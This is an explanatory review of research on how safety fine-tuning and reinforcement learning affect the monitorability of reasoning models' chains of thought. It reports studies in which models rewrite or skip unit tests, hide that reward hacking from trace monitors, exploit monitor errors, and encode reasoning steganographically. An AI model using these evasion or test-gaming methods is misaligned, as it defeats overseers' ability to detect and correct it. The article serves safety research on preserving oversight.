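# Training on reasoning traces in safety fine-tuning: effects on monitoring, honesty of reasoning and generalization

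## What does it mean to supervise a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. The working appears in a marked block at the start of the response, and researchers call it a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. For example, suppose the prompt x is "A train leaves at 14:50 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The trace z might be "95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, an hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and another 35 minutes makes 16:25." The answer y is "16:25."

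Traces help models with harder problems, and they also let a monitor, which can be a person or another model, check for signs of misbehavior. Sometimes these signs are explicit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in the traces of models that were exploiting flaws in their reward functions or manipulating data.

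Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, follow rules and act honestly. When developers fine-tune a reasoning model this way, they must choose how to treat its reasoning trace. They can train the model to imitate a trace, score the traces it writes, leave the reasoning block empty, or exclude the block from the training signal. Their choice may affect how much a monitor can learn from the model's traces afterwards, whether the trace contributes to the answer, and how far the safe behavior carries over to situations outside the training data.

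### Imitation, and what a mask does

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example texts and adjusts the model's weights so that each next token of the example becomes more probable. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, defines the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) as the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the target tokens. Multiplying each term by a mask m makes it explicit which tokens count:

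L = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, including both the reasoning block and the answer, and p is the probability the model currently gives to the target token. The mask mₜ is 1 if a token counts toward the loss and 0 if it does not. With natural logarithms, a token that already has probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives low probability.

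A masked token adds nothing to the loss, but it stays in the text, and every later prediction still depends on it. Hugging Face's software masks tokens by giving them the label −100, and it masks the prompt by default when a dataset stores prompts and responses separately.

Now take a refusal. The prompt x asks for a way into a neighbor's email account. The trace z is "The account belongs to someone else, and nothing suggests that the neighbor agreed. I should decline." The answer y is "I can't help you get into someone else's account." A developer can put this example into the training set in five ways. (The tags that open and close the block count as part of the block.)

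| Treatment | What precedes the answer | Tokens with m = 1 | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in the loss | Prompt and full trace | Block and answer | Writing this trace after this prompt, and this refusal after this trace |
| Trace masked | Prompt and full trace | Answer only | This refusal, once this trace is in place |
| Empty block in the loss | Prompt and two tags with nothing between them | Both tags and answer | Closing the block at once, and this refusal after an empty block |
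| Empty block masked | Prompt and two tags with nothing between them | Answer only | This refusal after an empty block |
| No block | Prompt only | Answer only | Starting the refusal at the point where a block would have opened |

The two treatments with a full trace differ in which parts of the chain rule they train. For a prompt x, trace z and answer y, log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z). Training with the trace in the loss raises both terms. Masking the trace means training raises only the second, so the model learns to refuse after the given reasoning but isn't directly trained to produce that reasoning. If the trace has 300 tokens and the answer has 30, the trace contributes ten of every eleven per-token terms in the unmasked sum, so training the model to refuse is mostly training it to write a certain kind of reasoning.

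Including an empty reasoning block in the loss trains the model to skip reasoning. The probabilities at any position add up to one, so raising the probability of the closing tag right after the opening tag lowers the probability of the tokens that could have begun a trace. If a reasoning model gives an immediate closing tag a probability of 0.01 and a typical answer token 0.9, that one tag adds as much to the loss as about forty answer tokens. Masking the empty block removes this effect, but the model still practices refusing after an empty block. In use, if it still reasons, it will have to refuse after a full one.

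Leaving out the reasoning block does not avoid the problem, because the first word of the refusal then takes the place of the opening tag, and there is no tag to mask. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) uses two models that handle this tag differently. Qwen3-8B has to generate the whole block itself, while Olmo-3-7B's prompt template inserts the opening tag before the model writes anything. The same dataset can therefore put different tokens into the loss for different models.

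Developers can train a model to skip its reasoning without intending to. As Twist and colleagues point out, many datasets for customizing models contain no traces, and the missing reasoning must be represented somehow when the data is put into a reasoning model's template. Given separate prompts and responses, Hugging Face's trainer computes the loss on the whole response. Its manual includes an example of a medical dataset with the trace written into the response, so the loss covers the trace. It would also cover an empty reasoning block in the same place. Twist and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on data without traces can quickly suppress a model's own traces, even where its answers stay good.

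A loss mask controls only which tokens the model is trained on directly. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training on the answer alone can still change the reasoning, in ways that can't be predicted from the loss formula.

### When the model writes its own training text

In reinforcement learning (RL) there is no example to imitate. The model writes an attempt, z and then y, a grader returns a reward R, and the update makes the tokens of highly scored attempts more likely. In the simplest version the update follows

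R · ∇[log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)]

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights. The reward multiplies both terms. Even a grader that never looks at the trace changes the probability of the trace's tokens, since they were part of an attempt that did well or badly.

Under outcome supervision, the reward R(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. Under process supervision, it also depends on the reasoning z, so the reward is R(x, z, y). Suppose a model makes two attempts at a programming task and rigs the tests in both, with identical final code. The first trace states the plan to rig them, while the second describes a routine repair. An outcome grader has to give both attempts the same reward, high if it misses the rigging and low if it catches it, so it doesn't favor either trace. A process grader that penalizes mentions of rigging favors the second trace,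 even though the code is just as bad. Several groups have tested whether real models drift toward traces like the second under this pressure.

Korbak and colleagues count rewards for shorter traces, valid steps, a certain style, or the absence of offensive content as process supervision. A length penalty therefore qualifies, even though its designer may care only about cost. They also suggest that supervising the reasoning might make models reason in safer ways and could help with tasks whose answers are hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise allows that process supervision could be the right choice even if it degrades monitoring.

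SFT with the trace in the loss also supervises the trace directly. It trains the model to reproduce a given trace instead of grading traces the model writes, and the loss does not measure whether the given trace matches how the model reaches its answers. The best-known argument against supervising traces is about RL, and it does not automatically apply to imitation.

### Why overseers value ungraded traces

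Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, made that argument in July 2025. It starts from a contrast with older models. When a user asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, the steps are part of its output, which has been trained to look helpful and harmless, so there is little reason to expect them to contain anything unflattering.

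By contrast, Korbak and colleagues describe the traces of a reasoning model trained on outcomes as latent variables, comparable to a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output). Training shapes these traces only through their contribution to a well-rewarded answer, so a trace can contain things that the training would have punished in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the same point by comparing the trace to private human thought, which nobody punishes. It adds that RL in effect searches for traces that help the model reach a high reward, so they should contain reasoning that helps produce the answer.

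Even an "ungraded" trace can come under training pressure, and Korbak and colleagues name several ways this can happen. If training rewards answers for looking good to human raters, it changes some of the weights that also produce the trace. If raters see traces, their preferences may reflect what they saw, and a reward model trained on those preferences may then influence the trace without ever reading one. If engineers use traces to find and close loopholes in their training environments, the remaining loopholes are the ones that models exploited without mentioning them. OpenAI adds that a model may do better by avoiding lines of thought that tend to end in low-reward answers.

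These points don't refute the argument, but they make its distinction a matter of degree. Korbak and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much direct or indirect pressure makes a trace uninformative. They think a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment, and they do not call for an unconditional ban on supervising traces.

### Needing to write it down, or merely tending to

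Even a trace that training has not shaped at all helps a monitor only if it contains the relevant reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give necessity and propensity as two reasons why it might.

The necessity of reasoning in writing comes from the model's architecture. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, with information moving only from lower layers to higher ones. A result computed near the top can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Propensity is weaker than necessity, because the model tends to reason in writing but could do without the trace.

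The train problem at the start is a case of propensity. Current models can produce "16:25" without any working, so the steps in z may have had nothing to do with the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that on easy tasks a trace may be an after-the-fact rationalization. They therefore tested only on hard benchmarks, and only on problems the model had solved. A second model scored each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a human can follow it) and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Five reasoning models averaged between 95% and nearly 100% of the maximum on both. These results are encouraging about the default behavior of 2025 models on hard problems, but the test did not attempt to measure what happens when a model tries to conceal something.

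A model probably doesn't need a long chain of steps to see that it should refuse a request to break into a neighbor's email. The trace in a typical refusal example therefore depends on the model's propensity to write out its reasoning, rather than a need to, and fine-tuning can change that propensity. A carefully planned act of sabotage is more likely to require written reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues note that even then the model could write down only the harmless part.

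As models get better at solving problems without written working, more tasks shift from necessity, where a model has to write out its reasoning, to propensity, where it can but doesn't need to. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

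### Monitorability, faithfulness and controllability

People often confuse three properties of traces that can vary independently. One is faithfulness, which is how fully a trace reports the factors that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues observe that nobody can measure it directly, because no tools exist for reading a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is about to do harm. This depends on the monitor as much as on the text. In the paper's example, a faithful output in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that knows no French. Monitorability also doesn't require a complete account of a decision, since a trace may leave out most of what went into it and still mention the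 one fact that reveals a cheat. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, to cover whatever evidence is available, including actions and outputs, so a system with useless traces can still be monitorable to some degree. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, though, monitors that saw only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

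Controllability is how well a model can shape the content or form of its reasoning on request. A model with high controllability could conceal things in its reasoning if it had reason to, but it does not necessarily do so. The AISI tests found that newer models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) treat controllability and the ability to solve problems without a trace as imperfect proxies for monitorability. They found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, and they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)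 report from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

To put a number on monitorability, an evaluator needs cases where the truth is known. One method that Guan and colleagues use is to set a programming task that is impossible to do honestly: if the tests pass, the model must have subverted them, and the evaluator can check whether the monitor noticed. They score the monitor by

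g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it lets through. A monitor that flags 90 of 100 bad cases and lets through 80 of 100 innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

The more familiar F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct, changes with how common misbehavior is. The monitor just described has an F1 of 0.86 on those 200 cases. On 100 bad cases among 10,000 innocent ones, with the same two rates, its F1 falls to 0.08, while g-mean² stays at 0.72. Safety fine-tuning is supposed to make misbehavior rarer, so comparing F1 scores could make traces look less revealing when only the model's conduct had improved. But g-mean²'s stability also means that it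 doesn't reflect how many false alarms people must review. In the larger set, the monitor raises 2,000 of them to catch 90 real cases.

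## What happens when training rewards or penalizes what the reasoning says?

Suppose a model trains by RL on hard programming tasks, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Honest solutions pass 30% of the time, so they earn 0.3 on average. The model can also rewrite the tests so that they always pass, which earns 1. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. The model often mentions the hack in its trace before carrying it out, so the developers add a monitor that reads the trace and subtracts a penalty from the reward if the hack is mentioned.

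| Attempt | Average reward, no penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Open hack (the trace mentions it) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Silent hack (the trace doesn't) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 0.5, an open hack still gets more reward than an honest solution. With a penalty of 1, it gets less, but a silent hack gets the most. A larger penalty can't change that, because the monitor flags only text that a silent hack leaves out.

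RL can only reinforce attempts that the model actually makes, so the result also depends on which attempts it makes during training. Many RL methods compare each attempt with the average for the same task and make the above-average ones more likely. Suppose the penalty is 1, so that an open hack earns 0, a silent hack earns 1 and an honest solution earns 0.3 on average. If the model makes 8 honest solutions, 7 open hacks and 1 silent hack, the average reward is (8 × 0.3 + 7 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 16, or about 0.21. Honest solutions are about 0.09 above this on average, and the silent hack is about 0.79 above it. Training therefore makes both more likely and open hacks less likely, and at first the model seems to improve. But each silent hack is reinforced nine times as strongly as the average honest solution. Once the model makes more than three silent hacks for every seven open ones, the average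 reward passes 0.3 and training starts to make honest solutions less likely.

The developers could also look for silent hacks in the code itself. If a second monitor catches a fraction q of them and cancels their reward, a silent hack earns an average reward of 1 − q, and honesty earns the highest average reward only if q is above 0.7.

### The OpenAI experiment

Earlier research had mostly treated process supervision as the safer choice, because a model graded only on outcomes can reach a right answer through bad reasoning or a high score through cheating. An experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025 by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, complicated this view. Most later work on the subject starts from that experiment.

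They first measured how much a monitor gains from reading traces. An older model, GPT-4o, monitored one of OpenAI's frontier reasoning models for cheating while it trained on coding tasks. The model in training had to make every unit test (a small automatic check of a program) pass. It found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. One was to quit the program before all the tests had run, and the other was to raise an error that made the testing software skip them. A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the team knew how many the monitor had missed. GPT-4o caught 95% of the hacks when it could see traces and actions, but only 60% when it could see just actions and outputs. Without the traces, it caught only 40% of the early exits.

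Baker and colleagues also tried penalizing plans to cheat, using a weaker model on similar tasks. They deliberately made it possible for the model to edit the tests, although they instructed it not to in the prompt. They counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. GPT-4o again served as the monitor, but this time it read only the trace. In the baseline run, the reward depended only on the tests. In the other run, an attempt also had to avoid triggering the monitor, which is roughly equivalent to the penalty of 1 in the invented example.

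In the baseline run, the model cheated more as training went on, and its reasoning showed this so openly that by the halfway point the monitor caught almost every case. The penalized model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. However, it still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call "a fairly high rate" (they plot the rates as curves and give no percentages), and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to near zero. They named this obfuscated reward hacking, where obfuscation means that the reasoning no longer shows a behavior the model still carries out.

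The penalized model must have learned to produce hacks that its traces don't reveal, because the baseline model produced hardly any. If the baseline had produced more of them, the catch rate could have fallen without any change in the traces, because the penalty could have removed only the hacks that traces revealed.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, includes a reasoning trace from each run. The baseline model writes that it can skip all the tests, and then skips them. The penalized model's trace begins "Nothing problematic here" and discusses possible causes of a bug at some length. The model then deletes the check that its code was failing. The trace's only hint of this is a remark at the end that the test might be adapted to the program's behavior.

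### Early gains, and a turn that is hard to see

Baker and colleagues use "low" and "high" optimization to describe how far training against the monitor has gone, not how large the penalty is. Early in that training, the penalized model found more genuine solutions than the baseline without hacking more.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers also used the monitor to filter the baseline model's attempts, but not to train it. The model tried each task up to 32 times, and the first attempt that passed the monitor counted as its answer. About a quarter of the way through training, the rate of hacks that passed the monitor began to climb quickly for the penalized model but stayed low for the baseline. By the middle of training, however, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the baseline model's attempts. A developer would at least notice those rejections, whereas the penalized model always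 had an attempt that passed.

Developers could try to stop training before the model starts hiding its cheating, but Baker and colleagues could identify that point only because their tasks let them detect cheating without the monitor. In ordinary training, the monitor's flags become rarer whether the model stops cheating or only stops writing about it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat weaker or more expensive model in exchange for traces that remain informative. OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on the traces of frontier models. It suggested that developers who want to show users presentable reasoning have a separate model summarize or clean up the trace, so that the original can stay as it is.

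Baker and colleagues point out two limits of the experiment. First, the monitor couldn't see the code, and one that could would have had a good chance of noticing a gutted test. Second, the cheating was simple. Editing a test doesn't take a long plan, so the model tended to write about it but never needed to. The experiment doesn't show how the same penalty would affect a hack that takes pages of reasoning to work out.

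### What later experiments changed

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have since found the same result outside OpenAI. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, they trained open models with 7 billion parameters in three environments, each with a loophole. In the first, the model could see two of the three tests for each programming task, so it could write code for just those two. In the second, the grader for hard mathematics problems accepted any negative number. In the third, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and the grader checked only the syntax. When the reward included a bonus for looking honest to a monitor that read the trace, the monitor became less accurate in all three environments. On the programming tasks, hacking fell for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps and then came back. Baker and colleagues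 saw the same early improvement and later reversal. Anwar and colleagues encouraged hacking by fine-tuning on some examples of it before the programming runs and by including hints about the loophole in the mathematics prompts. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of what a monitor bonus does to a model that already hacks than of how hacking starts.

Another model also graded the final traces for legibility and coverage, two measures of trace quality introduced by Emmons and colleagues. Compared with training on the task reward alone, the monitor bonus raised average coverage from 0.8 to 1.7 out of 4 on programming and from 2.1 to 3.3 on mathematics, while legibility stayed near the maximum. So on two of the three tasks, the traces looked more complete even as the monitor got worse at telling hacks from honest work. A well-written account of an honest solution presumably scores well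 on legibility and coverage even when the model then submits something else.

Grading only the answer can also make traces less revealing. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with flawed rewards that graded only the output. A monitor reading the traces flagged just 18% of the resulting hacks. In two of the three environments that Anwar and colleagues used, monitor accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward included no monitor.

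Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the monitor's mistakes in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes no reasoning trace, and penalized it whenever a monitor flagged its programs as hacks. The monitor was either a language model that read the program or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. Despite the penalty, the model was hacking by the end of most runs.

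Artificial monitors served as a comparison. They knew the truth but gave a wrong verdict at random in a fixed share of cases. With an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the model favored honest attempts. Even at 70% accuracy, the artificial monitors did at least as well as realistic monitors whose initial accuracy was equal or higher. Unlike random mistakes, the mistakes of realistic monitors follow patterns that a model can learn. For instance, the language-model judge was easier to fool when text explaining the program followed the code. Such explanations accompanied 5% of hacks in runs without a monitor and 29% in runs with the judge.

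Training against a monitor can lower the q of the invented example, so a developer who measures the monitor's accuracy before training may badly misjudge how well it will work by the end. This happened with Qwen3-4B even though it had no trace to obfuscate, so moving the penalty from the reasoning to the answer doesn't remove the problem, though it does avoid making the trace less trustworthy.

The damage is not inevitable and can be reversed. In 2026 OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after accidentally grading some traces of several released models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an objective that rewards informative traces and can undo obfuscation a model has already learned.

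### Forbidden words and their replacements

When reasoning about a behavior disappears from a trace, the model may no longer need to write it down, or it may be writing it in another form. The first explanation probably applies to the test-editing model. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, designed tasks to produce the second. Their models needed the trace to get the answer right, and training penalized words that the trace would normally use. The monitor simply searched for forbidden strings.

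In one task, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied large numbers. When Skaf and colleagues penalized the asterisk, the model wrote "times" instead. They then banned seven common ways of writing multiplication, and it switched to a typesetting command for the multiplication dot. After they banned about 70 alternatives, it settled on a rare character that looks almost like an asterisk. The arithmetic stayed the same throughout.

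Another task gave the model the starting side of a coin and a series of flips, each described only as landing on the same side as the previous one or a different side. The model had to work out the final side. When "Heads" and "Tails" were forbidden, it learned to write "R" and "L" instead. To test whether the model used these letters in its reasoning, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the trace themselves. When they supplied only the opening words of the first line, the model got 98% of 320 problems right. When they also supplied the same letter for every problem, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, showing that the model was reasoning from the letters in its trace.

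The last task tested whether the habit spreads. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in short stories know and believe, and training penalized the use of certain character names. At first the model nearly stopped using names, and its answers got worse. They recovered as it began to use initials, nicknames, generic nouns and other stand-ins. It also replaced names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned to avoid names in general, not just a list of replacements.

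However, some of the sample traces from the story task look more like muddled reasoning than like a code. One treats a name in the question as a typing error and continues with a different character. Skaf and colleagues ran their causal test only on the coin task, so the evidence that the stand-ins for names carry information in the story task is less direct. Accuracy dropped when the names disappeared and recovered when the substitutes appeared.

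These experiments were small, and their setup gave the models a good deal of help. Only one of three coin-flip runs learned the trick. Skaf and colleagues let the models master the coin and arithmetic tasks before introducing the penalties, and they penalized very short responses because the easiest way to avoid forbidden words is to write nothing. A string search is also about the weakest monitor possible, since anyone who read "R" and "L" in a problem about coins would soon work out what they stood for.

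### Hiding a computation in innocent-looking text

It would be more worrying if a trace read like ordinary work on one problem while the model used it to compute something else. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that neither of the 2025 experiments demonstrated this. Baker and colleagues did not show that their model used the obfuscated text to compute anything, and in Skaf and colleagues' experiments the model wrote its reasoning openly, in unusual notation.

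Schulz and colleagues divided steganographic reasoning into two parts. One is message hiding, in which the model conceals values it has been given in an innocent-looking answer. The other is encoded reasoning, in which the model computes step by step in a strange format without trying to look innocent. To combine them, the model has to answer an ordinary question, hide a running calculation in the surface form of the answer, and read its own hidden values back to continue. To separate this ability from the willingness to use it, they explicitly trained or prompted models to reason this way in the answer, with the normal reasoning block left empty.

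Under RL, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned encoded reasoning almost at once and message-hiding within about a hundred training steps. Its accuracy on steganographic reasoning was still 69% after 760 training steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It hid the first value correctly but was close to guessing from the third onward, which suggests that it worked out one or two reasoning steps internally and then had no earlier result to continue from.

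SFT on worked examples meant the models didn't have to find a method themselves, but learning to reason in hidden form still took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as learning to hide messages. In one set-up, the same Qwen model needed 500 steps to hide messages reliably and 10,200 to reason in hidden form. Several other models did not learn to reason this way within their training budget. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the task is hard because a single pass through the network must decode the last value, update it, encode the result and continue a sensible answer to the visible question, but they did not test this.

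The one exception was a task whose visible work was to pack items into a bag by trying out various selections. Here models learned steganographic reasoning under prompting, RL and SFT alike. The Qwen model mastered it in about 20 RL steps. A much larger model learned it in 30 steps from a reward for the final answer alone, although the prompt had described the hiding scheme. A model can try selections in any order, so its choices can carry hidden information without spoiling the visible work. Schulz and colleagues warn that the records of real AI agents are full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program.

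If a harmful plan takes a long calculation, and models can't hide long calculations in innocent text, then a trace without the calculation gives an overseer good evidence that the model isn't carrying out the plan. The new results support that inference more than the 2025 experiments seemed to allow. They support it less for the strongest systems, because Schulz and colleagues could only prompt frontier models and did their training on open ones. Where one model succeeded and another failed at the same RL or prompting task, the more capable model succeeded.

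### When the reasoning and the answer are both meant to be good

In the experiments with monitors and forbidden words, the two parts of the reward conflicted. The tests rewarded hacking and the monitor penalized writing about it, so only a hack that the trace didn't mention satisfied both. In safety data, the two parts usually don't conflict. In the earlier example of a request for a way into a neighbor's email account, suppose that refusing earns 1, complying earns 0, and a trace that considers whether the neighbor agreed earns another 0.5. The best attempt considers consent and refuses, for a total of 1.5. Helping with the break-in after a blameless trace earns only 0.5. A model gains nothing by hiding its reasons here, so the result from Baker and colleagues gives no direct reason to expect obfuscation. Nor does it prove that all training on safety reasoning ruins the trace.

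However, this reward does not favor a trace that determines the decision over one that merely accompanies it. A model that decides to refuse at once and then adds a paragraph about consent also earns 1.5.

Grading errors can also bring back the old conflict. If a misleading answer looks helpful and harmless to the grader, it earns full marks, while a trace that mentions the deception loses points. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that monitorability can fall during training on safety data. It reports an RL run that trained a model that handles images and text on a safety dataset for 200 steps. The model's safety reward rose from 0.617 to 0.852. Monitorability, measured by g-mean², rose from 0.648 to 0.685 by about step 80 and then fell to 0.394. Part of that fall could be a selection effect, if training first removed the bad cases with the most revealing traces,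 and baseline monitorability was too far from perfect to rule this out. Still, a developer who tracked only the safety reward would have missed the fall.

Rules about what a trace may contain differ from rewards for good reasoning because they also apply to innocent traces. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help making a dangerous chemical. The model may go over hazardous details in its trace before it refuses. Developers who want to show users the trace have a reason to train those details away, but doing so may also remove signs of harmful intent. Skaf and colleagues worry more broadly that penalizing something as trivial as profanity could teach a model to be evasive about serious things. This is speculation for now, since their evidence shows generalization only from some names to other names.

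Reasoning traces may become less monitorable even without incentives to hide information. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that a model with unusually controllable traces was less monitorable than the model it came from, even when nobody told it to hide anything. The model carried out side tasks without mentioning them in its reasoning. Safety fine-tuning that teaches a model to reason in a prescribed form might also make its traces more controllable, though nobody has shown that it does.

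Much safety fine-tuning trains the model to imitate written traces, without using rewards. Baker and colleagues called the effect of such training on monitoring unclear. They were concerned that supervised fine-tuning could introduce less revealing traces before RL begins, which RL could then reinforce.

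## Does imitating written reasoning make a model's own reasoning less revealing?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example text, which lowers the probability of the alternatives. If the example traces never mention something, the model becomes less likely to mention it, even though the training doesn't penalize anything the model writes. This happens whether or not the developer wanted it.

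A short formula gives the strength of this effect. Suppose a model gives a token probability p at some point in a trace, and that token comes next in a share f of the training examples that reach the same point. The model computes p from a raw score called a logit, and the average slope of the loss with respect to that logit is

p − f

Training therefore lowers the token's score when p is greater than f, raises it when p is less than f, and leaves it unchanged when they are equal. For example, if a model would write "skip" (as in "skip the tests") with probability 0.3 and no example continues that way, training lowers the score, much as a penalty on the word would. Long traces rarely reach exactly the same point, so in practice the model also applies what it learned at similar points.

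When a model trained with a penalty happens to find a well-rewarded way to hide something, RL reinforces it. SFT only trains the model to imitate the examples, so it can teach concealment methods that are already in them but can't discover new ones.

### How filtering can select silent misbehavior

Developers can introduce concealment into the training examples without intending to. They often collect more traces than they need and discard some, and they may judge the trace as well as the answer. For instance, makers of open-weight models have discarded traces that were hard to understand. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attempts at programming tasks. In 800 the model solves the task honestly, in 180 it rigs the tests and mentions this in the trace, and in 20 it rigs them without mentioning it. The developer can discard every trace that mentions a hack, or can check the code, which catches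 three quarters of the hacks whether or not the traces mention them.

| Filter | Honest | Open hacks | Silent hacks | Hacks as a share of the data | Share of hacks that the trace mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 180 | 20 | 20% | 90% |
| Trace filter | 800 | 0 | 20 | 2.4% | 0% |
| Code check | 800 | 45 | 5 | 5.9% | 90% |
| Both | 800 | 0 | 5 | 0.6% | 0% |

The trace filter leaves fewer hacks than the code check, but it removes none of the silent ones, which are now the only hacks left in the data. A model that copied the proportions exactly would hack in 2.4% of its attempts, and a monitor reading its traces would catch none of those hacks. After the code check alone, the model would hack in 5.9% of its attempts, but the monitor would miss only a tenth of those hacks, or 0.6% of all attempts.

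The trace filter distorts the data this way only when bad answers get through. If the developer could find and discard every hack, the data would contain no examples of hacking, whether or not the traces mentioned it. In safety data, bad answers may be harder to find than a rigged test. A flattering or subtly misleading answer can follow a trace that looks careful, and a reviewer who reads the trace first may well keep the answer.

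Filtering also makes SFT similar to RL when the attempts are the model's own. Imitating the attempts that pass a filter gives the same first update as RL with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. A developer who repeatedly samples attempts, filters them by their traces and fine-tunes on those that pass is therefore training against a monitor, even though every step uses the ordinary SFT loss.

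### Models copy the form of a trace, including its gaps

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026), in a research note for the evaluation group METR, give a small example of a model copying an omission. They wanted to teach four open models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it all in capitals or without commas. To make the training data, they had each model solve problems without such an instruction, then added one to the prompt and edited the trace to comply. The traces contained no discussion of the instructions because the models had reasoned before the instructions were added.

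Reasoning models sometimes comment on instructions like these while they think. They generally did so less after the fine-tuning, which Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh attribute to the training data lacking such comments. Nothing was at stake in these tasks, but the pattern would worry an overseer because something in the prompt shaped the model's output and the trace became less likely to mention it.

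Imitation can also disconnect a model's written reasoning from its answer, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues found in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on synthetic grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step of a trace. When the training traces included unnecessary steps, the models' own traces did too. A short, focused trace therefore doesn't show that a model worked out which steps it needed, because the model may have just learned to write that kind of trace.

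In a more extreme version, every training problem came with a trace from an unrelated problem, followed by the right answer. The models never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems within the range of difficulty they had trained on. They got nearly all problems with up to four operations right but only about 20% of those with fifteen, not much better than the 15% they would have got by always answering zero. So the models learned to imitate irrelevant reasoning and to solve the easy problems without it. These were tiny models, and no developer would use such data on purpose. But where deciding whether to refuse is just as easy, a model could likewise learn to imitate a safety trace without using it.

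### Learning to control the trace

A model that habitually leaves things out of its reasoning doesn't necessarily have the ability to choose what to leave out. In March 2026 OpenAI released CoT-Control, a benchmark for this ability, described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces that comply.

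The 13 models OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their traces often included a remark that the model was breaking the instruction, and the model then kept breaking it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI took these results as a sign that models might also be unable to hide their reasoning from a monitor. It called the benchmark a proxy because the ideal test would use a model that has its own reasons to evade monitoring.

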